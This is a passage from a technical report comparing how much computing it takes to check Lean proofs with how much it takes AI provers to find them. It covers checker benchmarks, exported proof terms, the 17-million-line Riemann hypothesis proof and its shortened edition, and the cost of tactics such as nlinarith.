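| Official kernel | C++ | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB |
| con-leche | Lean | 17.0 min | 4.9 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB |
| nano-lean | Rust | 63 s | 5.0 GB |

The Lean Kernel Arena estimates these times by counting the instructions a checker executes and assuming six billion per second, so that results from different machines are comparable. The estimates don't include any speedup from running on several threads. Nanoda, for example, uses four threads in the arena, so it should finish in less than 16 minutes.

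Older wall-clock timings are of the same order. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro replayed Mathlib and the libraries it depends on using one thread of an Intel i7-1255U laptop processor. The official kernel took 44.5 minutes, and Carneiro's own checker, lean4lean, took 58.8 minutes.

By the arena's figures, the official kernel needs about 15% as much processor time as a full build, well above the 4% in the 2024 profile. Several things could explain the difference. The build and the replay used versions of Mathlib some months apart, and only one of the two times was measured by a clock. The arena's checkers also have to read a very large text file and check Lean's standard library, though the library adds less than two minutes for the official kernel. Changes that sped up elaboration after 2024 would also have increased the kernel's share. Elaboration still takes most of the time in both estimates.

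The checkers' times differ by more than this uncertainty. Nano-lean needs about a thirtieth of the official kernel's time and a two-hundredth of the time for a full build. It also gave the right verdict on all 247 of the arena's tests that have a known answer, 97 of which are invalid proofs. This is good evidence that it works, though tests can't rule out an undiscovered bug. Chris Bailey, who programmed the checker nanoda, attributed its speed to having only one job, which allows simpler data structures and memory management than the official kernel's (Bailey and Breitner, 2026).

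*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes con-leche as a formally verified checker, written after AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Con-leche takes half as long as the official kernel, so in this case at least, the stronger assurance of a verified checker does not require extra time.

These figures are all averages over a library that people wrote and tuned to compile quickly. Carneiro calls the worst-case time for comparing two terms "galactically large", and kernels rely on heuristics to avoid it. One 1.2 MB arena test takes the official kernel 35.5 seconds, more than half the time it takes to check Lean's 332 MB core library.

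### Sending the script or the proof term

Since elaboration and kernel checking are separate, someone who has found a proof can choose what to send to others. A script is small, often a few kilobytes, but every recipient has to elaborate it again, using a version of Lean and Mathlib on which it still compiles. Elaboration also runs code supplied by the sender. The Lean Language Reference warns that tactics can perform arbitrary actions on the machine, so a recipient who distrusts the sender needs a sandbox.

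The alternative is to send the proof term, which Lean's exporter writes to a text file. *Export format*, a guide to these files, calls such a file "a complete exit from the Lean ecosystem". Recipients never run the sender's tactics. They don't have to trust the exporter either, because the checker examines the file's contents and can print the statement back in readable form.

Sharing an exported build saves computing when many people want to check the same large body of proofs. If ten recipients each built Mathlib from source, they would use about 36 thread-hours in total. If one party built and exported it and the ten replayed the export with the official kernel, they would use about nine thread-hours in total, with each recipient using only 34 minutes. A prover's owner has usually elaborated the proof already during the search, so even the first build may add little computing.

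The disadvantage of the export file is its size. It has 112 million lines, many times more than Mathlib's source, which had around a million when volunteers moved it to Lean 4 in 2023 and has grown since. At 100 megabits per second, the 5.9 GB file takes about eight minutes to transfer. That adds modestly to a 34-minute check with the official kernel, but it is more than seven times as long as a check with nano-lean. Compression should help a lot, since Ullrich reports that it shrank Lean's own stored files from 3.1 GB to 200 MB.

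For a single short theorem, sending the term may save no time. An independent checker starts without Mathlib loaded, so the file must also include every definition and lemma the theorem depends on, and the checker must check them all. Elaborating the script with Mathlib already loaded might take a second. This extra checking is largely why strict checkers that replay a proof's dependencies were many times slower than AXLE in a comparison by Xin and colleagues.

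A recipient who already trusts a copy of Mathlib can replay only the new part. Lean4checker, included in newer versions of Lean as leanchecker, can do this with Lean's compiled files by assuming the library is correct and running only the chosen modules through the kernel. However, compiled files are a weaker safeguard than a text export. The Lean Language Reference warns that lean4checker doesn't validate their format, so an attacker could craft a malformed file to mislead it.

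## How large is the gap when both sides are measured?

When an AI prover works on a hard problem, the search takes hundreds to tens of millions of times as much computing as the final check. The ratio can drop below a hundred when a prover that uses little computing works on an easy problem, and below one for software that barely searches. Few papers time both the search and the final check of the same proofs, so most of these ratios combine measurements from different sources with some assumptions.

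### Checks during the search and the check at the end

The checks an agent runs during a search are part of the work of finding the proof. Everyone else who wants to rely on the proof repeats only the final check.

Ganguly and colleagues released full records of EUREKA's runs, which show how much checking a search involves. In the 2,044 runs in which a single agent worked on a problem that EUREKA eventually solved, the language model took 85.8% of the elapsed time and Lean took 8.8%. The tool that used most of the Lean time tries up to 32 candidate steps at once and averages 26 seconds per call. All the Lean tools together took about 26 calls and seven minutes per solved problem.

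The final check is probably much shorter. In tests by Xin and colleagues, a new Lean process took about five seconds to check a typical competition proof. EUREKA's checks during the search took about 80 times as long. EUREKA's final check does more than compile the file. A tool called Comparator builds the original statements and the candidate proof in separate sandboxes, compares the statements and replays the proof in the kernel. Ganguly and colleagues do not report how long this takes.

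A final check can still take longer than any one check during the search. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system, EasyProver, whose Lean workers keep Mathlib loaded. Importing the libraries takes tens of seconds, but a worker that has already imported them elaborates a request in about 0.2 seconds. Comparator does the final check separately from these workers. If it has to import the libraries again, one final check takes as long as a hundred or more checks during the search. The search is still far larger overall, since EasyProver's hardest proofs each used more than 300 sub-agents.

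Lean accounts for 8.8% of EUREKA's time but a different share of its cost, because tokens and processors have different prices. On AlgoVeri, a benchmark where the agent writes a program and proves it correct, Lean ran for 7.6 minutes on the median solved task. At an assumed price of five cents an hour per processor core, those minutes cost 0.6 cents if Lean used one core throughout and 20 cents if it kept 32 cores busy. The tokens cost nine cents on average. EUREKA's published prices don't include the processor cost of running Lean.

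Systems that sample whole proofs do less checking. *Compile to Compress* (2026) reports that its prover compiles each sampled proof exactly once, and that this adds negligible compute to running the model.

Failed searches add to the cost of finding proofs but may never produce anything for a final check. EUREKA's tokens cost $307.24 over all eight benchmarks, and about $83 of that went on problems it never solved. The average unsolved problem cost 72 cents, six times as much as the average solved one.

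EUREKA's running times on PutnamBench have a long tail, as its costs do. The median was 59 minutes per solved problem, and the 99th percentile was 9.3 hours. Costs had a much shorter tail for proofs about programs, where the 99th percentile was between 3.4 and 8.2 times the median, compared with 18 times on PutnamBench.

### A ratio for AlphaProof

The evaluation of AlphaProof in *Formal Conjectures* makes it possible to price a single search step, which DeepMind calls a simulation. Without test-time training, 1,000 simulations took about 0.05 TPU-hours:

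0.05 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.18 TPU-seconds per simulation

A run of 16,000 simulations took about 0.8 TPU-hours, which gives the same figure of about 0.18 seconds per simulation on one chip. A one-second check therefore takes as long as five or six simulations.

The table compares these two runs and two of AlphaProof's larger budgets with final checks that take one second and 100 seconds on a single processor core.

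| Search | TPU-seconds | Ratio to a 1-second check | Ratio to a 100-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulations | 180 | 180 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 simulations | 2,880 | 2,880 | 29 |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43,200 | 43,200 | 432 |
| 500 TPU-days | 43.2 million | 43.2 million | 432,000 |

The search figures come from DeepMind, but both check times are assumptions rather than measurements of AlphaProof's own proofs. One second is close to the median check time that Xin and colleagues measured with Mathlib already loaded. A hundred seconds is deliberately high, since nine out of ten proofs in that test took about six seconds or less.

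The table also treats a second on an AI chip as equal to a second on a processor core, which understates the gap in money. If an hour on a TPU cost 50 times as much as an hour on a core, every ratio would be 50 times larger in money.

The budgets are upper limits, so a search that finds a proof early uses less. But when failed searches are included, the extra algebra proofs at the largest budget took roughly 3,000 TPU-days each, or 2.6 million times a 100-second check.

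### Cheap provers

The ratios are much smaller for the provers that now solve many of the same problems for cents. The next table again assumes five cents per core-hour, so a one-second check costs about 0.0014 cents and a 100-second check costs 0.14 cents.

| Search | Price | Ratio to a 1-second check | Ratio to a 100-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover, PutnamBench | $74 | 5.3 million | 53,000 |
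| Claude Opus 5.5, VeriContest (median) | $1.20 | 86,000 | 860 |
| EUREKA, PutnamBench | $0.17 | 12,000 | 120 |
| EUREKA, VERINA | $0.056 | 4,000 | 40 |

At the last of these ratios, 40 recipients each running a 100-second check would together spend as much as the prover's owner spent on tokens.

The gap in waiting time can be even smaller. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, the median time from an agent claiming a theorem to submitting a proof was 3.4 minutes. A 100-second check would take about half that time.

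When a program hardly needs to search, checking can take longer than finding. *Rtl2lean* (Lyu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that translates circuit designs into Lean and generates basic theorems about them, proving them largely from templates. The software produced 403 theorems in 0.65 seconds, and Lean took 5.57 seconds to check them, more than eight times as long. A template already supplies the idea of the proof, but Lean still has to elaborate every instance.

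Checking a proof can also take about as long as finding it when a specialized program does the search. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) tested a program that verifies multiplier circuits and writes a certificate for Lean to check. Over 192 circuits, the median ratio of checking time to the time spent producing the certificate was 1.0, and the maximum was 3.7. One family of circuits took the program up to 350 seconds to verify because it had to guess as many as 44,031 relations, but Lean checked those circuits in 20 to 54 seconds. Two other circuits had unusually large certificates, and each took Lean almost six minutes to check.

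### Does the gap grow with difficulty?

For a given prover, harder problems usually need more search, but their proofs also tend to be longer and so take longer to check. The gap grows only if search grows faster than checking.

EUREKA's records suggest that it does. The median proof added 77 lines to the original file on VERINA, 187 on PutnamBench and 479 on the olympiad problems. For every token it kept, the model wrote about 25 tokens on program verification, 38 on PutnamBench and 88 on the olympiad problems. An olympiad proof was therefore about six times as long as a VERINA proof and took roughly 20 times as much writing. If checking time is proportional to length, the gap between finding and checking was about three and a half times as large for the olympiad proof. Most of the increase in writing was associated with longer proofs, which also take more work to check.

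The increase is smaller when the problems are similar. The hardest class of VeriContest theorems had a median cost of $2.63 per theorem, only three times that of the easiest class.

Older kinds of search give similar evidence. Vampire is an automated prover for first-order logic that uses no language model. *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026) found almost no correlation between the time Vampire took to find a proof and the time Lean took to reconstruct and check it, though longer proofs did take longer to check. A proof that takes a long time to find can therefore be quick to check. These searches were limited to roughly five to ten seconds, however, and the pattern may not hold for longer searches.

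The final check of the largest proofs takes substantial computation. Molnár's *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (2026) reports checking a shortened version of the Riemann hypothesis proof on eight cores of a workstation. Building the proof took 49 minutes. A separate strict check, which included rebuilding much of Mathlib and running seven kernel checks, took 3 hours and 47 minutes. That is at most 30 core-hours, or about $1.50 at five cents per core-hour. Molnár gives no cost for finding the proof, but agents have used as much as $4,527 worth of tokens at list prices to formalize a single research paper. Even a search at that price would cost about 3,000 times as much as this check.

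### Are falling model prices closing the gap?

The gap in money narrows as finding proofs gets cheaper. A final check costs the same whichever system found the proof, so the 440-fold difference in price between Aleph Prover and EUREKA is also a 440-fold difference in the gap. Better management of the search also helps. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses its failed attempts to decide whether to keep trying or to break the problem down differently. On part of PutnamBench, this cut the average cost by 28% with no loss of performance.

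Small models have improved quickly too. In the VeriContest tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the sample theorems it attempted, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort for 48 cents each.

Trying a cheaper model first narrowed the gap between finding and checking proofs in money but widened it in waiting time. VeriContest reran the whole benchmark, giving each theorem first to the cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, and passing only its failures to Opus 5.5. The recorded cost fell from $1,792 to $643, though some sessions left no usage record. The median time per proof rose from about 3 minutes to 32, partly because of abandoned attempts and technical interruptions.

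If token prices fell another hundredfold and the price of checking stayed the same, EUREKA's tokens for a VERINA task would cost less than half as much as a 100-second check, but still 40 times as much as a one-second check.

The total cost of a search would not fall that far, because it also includes the checks EUREKA runs along the way. As long as a prover needs dozens of calls to Lean to find a proof, finding it will usually cost more than one final check, even if the model is free. This minimum cost could fall as models make fewer mistakes. Lean accepted 71% of the main VeriContest run's proofs at the first official check, although the agents could test drafts as often as they liked beforehand. A model that wrote a correct proof without testing it would need only one Lean check, and the remaining gap would depend on the price of the model's tokens.

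### The missing measurement

Better estimates would need the final check time of each prover's own proofs, which few papers report. The VeriContest team rechecked all 1,325 proofs from scratch in a clean copy of the project but published no times. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares provers by cost per solved problem. That cost includes only payments for language models, not the hardware that runs Lean, even though the default settings allow up to ten minutes for each check.

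One competition, the Lean Refactor Arena, does measure the work of checking finished proofs. Entrants rewrite working proofs, and part of their score is the reduction in heartbeats, Lean's unit of computational work. *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring* (Zhang, 2026) describes an entry that had four GPUs for up to 48 hours to improve 60 proofs, or as much as 3.2 GPU-hours per proof. Using that much computation to shorten a check makes sense only if a great many people will run the check or if the original is very slow.

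Heartbeats do not depend on the machine, but they don't measure running time. To measure it, a team could record how long its final check takes, along with the type of processor and the number of checks running at once. EUREKA and the VeriContest team already run a final check on every proof they accept, so they would only have to log the time.

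## How does the length of a machine-written proof affect checking?

Long proofs usually take longer to check than short ones, but the number of source lines is a poor predictor of how much longer. The size of the exported proof terms is a better predictor, at least for one fast checker. Most of the evidence comes from the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the same five theorems now have one proof of 17 million lines and another of about 76,000.

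### Checking 17 million lines

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, released it on 20 November 2026 as Lean source code with a four-page note. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that a prose version had run past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge decided not to publish it. Referees had no paper to read, so confidence in the result depended on the Lean checks. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, gives its length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 modules (single Lean files). That is about seven times as long as Mathlib.

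Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged checks run at MIT on the day of release. The first, compiling the source, finished without errors at 16:43 UTC, so it took at most about 17 hours. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports a compile time of 21 hours on a large rented Amazon machine. More processors would shorten this, because Lean can compile a module as soon as the modules it imports are ready. The longest chain of imports is 203 modules, so if each of those took a minute, a large enough cluster could compile the whole proof in under three and a half hours.

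Next, leanchecker replayed every module through Lean's official kernel. It finished about an hour and a half after the build and rejected nothing. Leanchecker does not recheck imported modules, so Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 from other libraries matched the official copies byte for byte.

For the independent checkers, Sutherland exported the proof to a text file of 61.6 GB, which compresses to 7.7 GB:

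| Checker | Time | Threads | Thread-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| con-leche | 3 min 15 s | 64 | 3.5 |
| nanoda | 27 min 42 s | 80 | 37 |
| Official kernel | still running at 22:05 UTC | 1 | unknown |

Con-leche checked about 1.47 million declarations (theorems, definitions and the auxiliary facts that Lean generates from them). At five cents per thread-hour, its check would cost about 17 cents and nanoda's about $1.85. Downloading the compressed file at 100 megabits per second takes ten minutes, three times as long as con-leche took to check it.

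Memory is more of an obstacle than time. Con-leche needed about 50 GB, far more than most laptops have. Sutherland recommends roughly 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space for running the strict checker Comparator.

Some checkers had trouble with the file for reasons unrelated to its length. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 declined the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Lean4lean accepted every compiled module, though five of them needed a second run with a higher step limit.

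It is unclear how long the official kernel took to check the exported file. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November certifying the proof, lists the official kernel among the checkers that had checked the file. But Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November neither of the kernel's two runs, one in default mode and one in "paranoid" mode, had finished. Maier's information may have been out of date, or the communities may have relied on someone else's run. Neither source gives a running time, but if Maier is right and nobody restarted the runs, they took more than a day. By then leanchecker had already put every module through the same kernel, so the outcome was hardly in doubt.

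Other people repeated much of this work. The joint statement mentions dozens of people who compiled the code and got the same export file. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a full compile, a replay and a nanoda check on servers at the University of Waterloo, all finished by 21 November.

Nobody has published how much computing Claude used to find the proof, so the ratio of finding to checking is unknown. The timeline in Alpöge's note runs from 6 October to 16 November, but it doesn't show how many copies of Claude were working. The length of the code gives a rough minimum for the cost of finding the proof. At ten tokens per line, writing 15 million lines once takes 150 million tokens, which would cost $150 at an assumed dollar per million. That is nearly 900 times the cost of con-leche's check, and it leaves out reasoning and failed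 attempts. The minimum would be lower if an ordinary program generated some of the files.

### Why machine proofs run long

A prover stops when Lean accepts its proof, and Lean accepts a clumsy proof as readily as an elegant one. Many machine-written proofs therefore contain steps that do nothing, as in this small example:

```lean
theorem eq_flip (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  have h2 : a + 0 = b := by simpa using h
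  exact h.symm
```

The `have` line proves a fact that the last line never uses. Lean still elaborates it, and the fact goes into the proof term, where the kernel checks it as well.

NanoProof looks for such steps in every proof it finds. It drops one tactic and tries the next tactic in its place. In the example, it would drop the `have` line and try `exact h.symm`, which works. Kripner and Straka report that this simplified 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic in a representative training run. They use the shortened proofs as training data and also prune the final proofs to make them easier to read.

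Lean reruns only the part of the proof below the dropped tactic, since the other branches stay the same. But after each successful removal, NanoProof starts again from the beginning, because one removal can make another possible. In the worst case, a proof of n steps needs n passes of n trials, and each trial reruns up to n tactics. That is at most 1,000 tactic runs for a ten-step proof but a trillion for one of 10,000 steps. This kind of pruning suits short proofs, but they are already so quick to check that pruning probably saves little time.

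The Riemann proof is long mostly because it builds the tools it needs, including large areas of established mathematics that Mathlib lacks. Jay reports that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the whole. Volunteers started a project called rh-trim to map the code and cut it down. Their software searched for code that the final theorems never use. Deleting all of it would remove at most about 8% of the whole, and the trimmed version never compiled. The module map also suggests that little of the code is left over, since at least one other module imports each module except the main one.

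So the proof used nearly all of the code, although much of it could have been avoided. Because a model can't read 175,187 modules at once, it probably proved similar facts many times in slightly different forms. It probably also built general theories where a special case would have been enough. Deleting unused code doesn't remove the repeated facts or the extra generality, because later modules depend on them.

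### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, five days after the release, the Anthropic researcher Luke Sernau posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. He made it with colleagues and Claude, which wrote all of the code. The proof comes in a compact edition and a readable one, which has about 300,000 lines of code and more documentation.

Sernau gave only a short account of the method, which Jay quotes. Sernau and Claude first unrolled the definitions, replacing each with its contents, until the argument became one long, flat proof. Steps that had been in separate modules then appeared together, so they could merge or remove them before folding the proof back into definitions and lemmas. Some parts needed new mathematics, such as a different argument to replace everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, an open question in number theory.

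| | Original | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|
| All lines | 17.4 million | 113,000 |
| Lines of code | about 15 million | 76,000 |
| Modules | 175,187 | 794 |
| Compile time | 21 hours on a large rented machine | 1 to 2 hours on 12 cores |
| Kernel checks | official kernel apparently unfinished after a day | six kernel runs within 5 hours |

The compact proof is 150 to 200 times shorter than the original, depending on whether blank lines and comments count. Compile time fell by a factor of 10 to 20, on a much smaller machine with 24 GB of memory and a stored copy of Mathlib. Processor time fell further, but how much further depends on how many cores the Amazon machine had, which Jay does not mention. If it had 100 cores in constant use, the original took 2,100 core-hours. The compact edition takes at most 24, so the reduction would be at least 88-fold.

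The effect on kernel checking is harder to measure. Rubinstein ran Comparator on the compact edition with Lean's kernel in both modes and with four independent checkers, and all six runs accepted the proof within five hours. There are no separate times for each checker. If the official kernel did take more than a day to check the original, it checked the compact edition at least about five times faster, and possibly far more.

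Part of those five hours went on rechecking results from Mathlib. In the Lean Kernel Arena, the official kernel, lean4lean, con-leche and nanoda together take 107 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib. The compact proof uses only part of Mathlib, but no rewrite can avoid rechecking Mathlib entirely. Sutherland also exported the five statements with their proofs left blank. That file was 351 MB and contained 51,692 declarations, because even stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean requires complex numbers, infinite sums and much else. The original export is 175 times larger, so a shorter proof could shrink it by at most a factor of 175.

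Shortening a proof mainly benefits people who compile it. At five cents per core-hour and 100 cores, building the original costs about $105, and building the compact edition costs at most $1.20. For someone who checks the export with con-leche, a shorter proof can save at most 17 cents, plus the download and a lot of memory.

Shortening a proof may be fairly cheap. An outside developer working on a separate short version said online that it was about 70% complete, at 35,000 lines, when Sernau's appeared. According to Jay, the developer used a single agent running GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 ChatGPT plan. If a complete version had cost a few hundred dollars, the savings would have covered that after a few people had built it.

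A short proof is also easier to study, which may matter more than reducing the computation needed to check it. When Sernau posted the compact edition, no mathematician had read it in full, and it had no accompanying paper.

### What does checking time depend on?

Line counts predict build times poorly. The next table gives the processor time per line for three builds. The figure for the compact edition assumes that all 12 cores were busy throughout, so it may be too high.

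| Library | Lines | Processor time to build | Seconds per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | about 2.5 million | 3.6 thread-hours | 0.005 |
| Riemann proof, compact edition | 113,000 | 12 to 24 core-hours | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Riemann hypothesis up to height 10^8 | 240 million | 240,000 CPU-hours | 3.6 |

The last row is a separate project, whose announcement theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes. It proves in Lean that the Riemann hypothesis holds up to a height of 10^8, a small part of what the full theorem covers. The build ran on a supercomputer and produced more than six million modules. Alpöge's proof covers every height, and Lean built it with far less computing, since the Amazon machine would have needed more than 11,000 cores to use 240,000 CPU-hours in 21 hours. Checking a general argument can take much less computing than checking a long series of calculations, even when the calculations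 establish less.

A line of the compact edition takes at least 0.4 seconds to build, which is at least 70 times as long as a line of Mathlib. Its makers wrote it to be as short as possible, so each line probably does more, and Mathlib's volunteers tune their code for speed. If the Amazon machine used 100 cores, the original also took about 0.4 seconds per line, so shortening the proof may have cut its build time roughly in proportion. Even so, line count would not be a good measure of checking time for proofs in general, since two proofs of equal length can differ a hundredfold in how long they take to check.

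The size of the exported file is a better predictor of the kernel's work, because the export contains the terms that the kernel checks. This table compares the original Riemann proof with the whole of Mathlib:

| | Mathlib | Riemann proof | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export size | 5.9 GB | 61.6 GB | 10 times |
| con-leche, memory | 4.9 GB | about 50 GB | 10 times |
| con-leche, time | 17 min | 3.5 thread-hours | 12 times |
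| nanoda, time | 16 min | 37 thread-hours | 139 times |
| Official kernel, time | 34 min | apparently over a day | over 40 times |

Con-leche's time and memory grew almost in proportion to the file's size, while the other two checkers slowed down much more. Nanoda's thread-hours may be inflated because they count all 80 threads as busy for the whole run, even if most were waiting while the program read the file. That can't explain the result for the official kernel, which uses only one thread. The Mathlib times are also estimates from instruction counts, which miss delays in fetching data from a very large memory. Con-leche and nanoda take about the same time on Mathlib, so a benchmark on one library can be little help in predicting which checker will be faster on a very different proof.

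A few difficult declarations could also slow one checker but not another, because each checker has its own shortcuts for comparing terms. They can't have mattered much for con-leche if it checks each declaration on a single thread. It finished the whole file in 195 seconds, so no declaration could have taken longer than that, which is 1.6% of the total thread time. The average declaration took under nine milliseconds.

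Lean4lean stopped at its step limit on five modules, or one in 35,000. All five used `decide +kernel`, a tactic that makes the kernel answer a yes-or-no question by computation. The length of the proof would not have revealed these modules in advance. They all passed when Sutherland raised the limit, but a gate with the default limit and no second run would have rejected a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

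## What does heavy automation inside a proof do to checking?

Heavy automation usually slows compilation far more than it slows the kernel. Some Lean tactics search for part of the proof during elaboration and, if they succeed, produce a proof term. Recompiling the script repeats the search, but the kernel can recheck the term without it.

Machine-written proofs often use these five:

| Tactic | What it searches for |
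|---|---|
| `simp` | Known equations that rewrite the goal into a simpler form |
| `aesop` | A tree of steps built from tagged lemmas, most promising first |
| `omega` | A contradiction among linear equations and inequalities over whole numbers |
| `nlinarith` | A contradiction among inequalities, after multiplying pairs of them |
| `grind` | A contradiction, using several engines that share the facts they derive |

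### AlphaProof's proof of an olympiad inequality

Problem 2 of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad concerns four real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 whose sum is 1. The task is to prove that S · P < 1, where S = a + 2b + 3c + 4d and P = a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d.

AlphaProof's proof, which Hubert and colleagues print in full, has only two steps. The first applies a Mathlib lemma, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, with a, b, c and d as both the weights and the numbers. This gives P ≤ Q, where Q is a² + b² + c² + d².

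The second step is a single call to `nlinarith` with five hints. One hint is the inequality P ≤ Q. The other four apply a lemma called `pow_three` to a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. These four look useless, since `pow_three x` only states that x³ = x · (x · x). They matter because of how `nlinarith` prepares its search:

1. It negates the goal, which gives S · P ≥ 1, and tries to derive a contradiction.
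2. Wherever a term of the form t² or t · t appears, it adds the fact that this term is at least zero. The hint `pow_three (a-b)` contains (a − b) · (a − b), so it brings in (a − b)² ≥ 0.
3. It multiplies the facts together in pairs and adds the products to the list.
4. It looks for a linear combination of everything on the list that yields a contradiction, treating each product of variables, such as a²b, as a separate unknown.

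By these rules, the search starts from about 19 facts: five hypotheses, the negated goal, five hints and eight squares (four from the `pow_three` hints and four from Q). A set of m facts gives m(m + 1)/2 products, counting each fact times itself, so 19 facts give 190. One more `pow_three` hint would add two facts (the equation and its square) and 41 products. Doubling the number of facts roughly quadruples the number of products. Another preparation step splits each hypothesis a ≠ b into the cases a < b and a > b. The number of branches can grow even faster, since n such hypotheses produce 2^n branches, according to mathlib's older documentation.

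Part of a suitable combination is easy to find by hand. Multiply Q − P ≥ 0 by each of a − b, b − c, c − d and d, none of which is negative, and add the results with coefficients 1, 3, 6 and 10. Since

(a − b) + 3(b − c) + 6(c − d) + 10d = a + 2b + 3c + 4d,

the total is S · (Q − P) ≥ 0. Together with the negated goal, this gives 1 ≤ S · P ≤ S · Q. It remains to show that S · Q < 1, which no longer involves variable exponents. A person could compare S · Q term by term with (a + b + c + d)³, which equals 1. `nlinarith` has to find coefficients for this part too, and the script does not record them, so Lean searches for them again at every compilation.

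The kernel has much less to do. Mathlib's *Deriving a proof of false*, the documentation for the last stage, describes the search result as a list of whole-number coefficients, one for each fact used. The tactic first moves everything to one side, so that each fact has the form t < 0, t ≤ 0 or t = 0. Another tactic, usually `ring`, proves that the weighted sum of the left-hand sides is exactly zero. The signs of the facts show that the same sum is below zero, which is a contradiction. The kernel checks these two arguments but does not process the products left out of the sum.

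Whether `nlinarith` will succeed is hard to predict. In a 2023 exchange, a user reported that it could prove 20x² − 60x + 90 ≥ 0 but failed when 19 replaced 20, although both inequalities hold for every x. Carneiro replied that the tactic is not complete for nonlinear arithmetic, so it can fail on true statements. It therefore makes sense for a prover to supply more hints than the proof needs, but each extra hint makes the search larger.

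### How much time the search takes

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a model to shorten proofs written by Goedel-Prover-V2 and other provers. They timed Lean on the proofs before and after, leaving out the time to load libraries. Four of their examples show how much depends on the choice of tactic:

| Problem | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 1983, Problem 6 | `nlinarith` with 18 hints became `nlinarith` with 6 | 5.57 s | 1.20 s |
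| A remainder problem | A check of 448 cases became one call to `omega` | 2.50 s | 0.50 s |
| AIME 1984, Problem 1 | A long stepwise proof became `simp_all` and `linarith` | 0.91 s | 10.84 s |
| A problem on common divisors | The shorter proof dropped an early call to `omega` | 4.87 s | 74.63 s |

In the first example, the number of products among the hints alone falls from 171 to 21. The time falls less steeply, presumably because Lean also has to process the other facts and build the proof.

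The last example shows that automation can also save time. The original proof considered each possible value of m up to 71, and `omega` eliminated 69 of them before the proof split on n, which left Lean with about 200 cases. The shorter proof omits that call and goes through up to 71 × 71 = 5,041 pairs.

Most of the shortened proofs were faster, though. Of 75 PutnamBench proofs, 50 sped up by more than 10%. Most of the checking time goes to tactics that affect the goal but run slowly, so the gain did not come from deleting tactics that have no effect. Gu and colleagues removed those first, which shortened the MiniF2F proofs by 9% but reduced Lean's heartbeats by less than 1%.

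Some tactics also produce large proof terms, which give the kernel more work. Gu and colleagues attribute the slowdown in the AIME example partly to this. Its `simp_all` call expands two sums, of 98 and 49 summands, one summand at a time. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured an extreme case in Mathlib, a proof that an 8 × 8 matrix has determinant 1. Its term has 561,653 nodes when written out in full but only 8,156 distinct ones, because a tactic produced the same subproofs many times. If a kernel caches what it has already checked, its work should be closer to the smaller number. `decide` can instead produce a very short term that requires a long computation to check.

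### How often do machine-written proofs use automation?

Aryal compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and compared their proof terms with Mathlib's. OpenAI's proofs called automation such as `ring` or `omega` five times as often:

| | OpenAI's library | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that call automation | 21% | 4% |
| Share of proof-term steps written by automation | 32% | 9% |
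| Median steps per theorem | 27.0 | 18.5 |

Automation thus increases the number of steps in OpenAI's proof terms by nearly half, compared with a tenth in Mathlib. If the kernel's time is proportional to the number of steps, this adds modestly to checking time, whereas a single badly chosen search can multiply elaboration time by ten. Aryal found that heavier use of automation explains most of the difference in length. The comparison does not control for subject matter, and Mathlib's volunteers polish their proofs for years. Human research projects had a median of 29 steps, slightly more than OpenAI's.

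A typical machine-written step states a small equation inside a longer proof and calls `omega` to prove it, and the equation is often used only once. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted such intermediate claims in four AI-written libraries and found between 0.81 and 3.22 per theorem, compared with 0.21 in Mathlib. It did not record how many of the claims rely on automation, but each one that does starts another search. Part of the difference may be due to writing proofs for one-time use, since Mathlib's own archive of such proofs has 0.89 claims per theorem.

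There is less evidence on individual provers. *FormalMATH* (2025) reports that the language-model provers of the time relied heavily on `aesop`, `simp` and `linarith`. They also often called `nlinarith` without first proving the intermediate steps it needed, and failed. All six AlphaProof proofs in Hubert and colleagues' supplement use automation, and three call `nlinarith`, but the sample is small and selective.

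Lean also runs more automation during the search for a proof than the finished proof shows. In EUREKA's records, the share of `nlinarith`, `norm_num` and `ring` among tactics in accepted proofs was 0.6 to 0.7 times their share among the tactics the agent tried. Ganguly and colleagues also found that arithmetic tactics were 3 to 4.5 times as common in proofs about mathematics as in proofs about programs. Proofs about programs split into cases more often and used `omega` two to three times as often. The `nlinarith` problem may therefore matter less for a gate that checks software.

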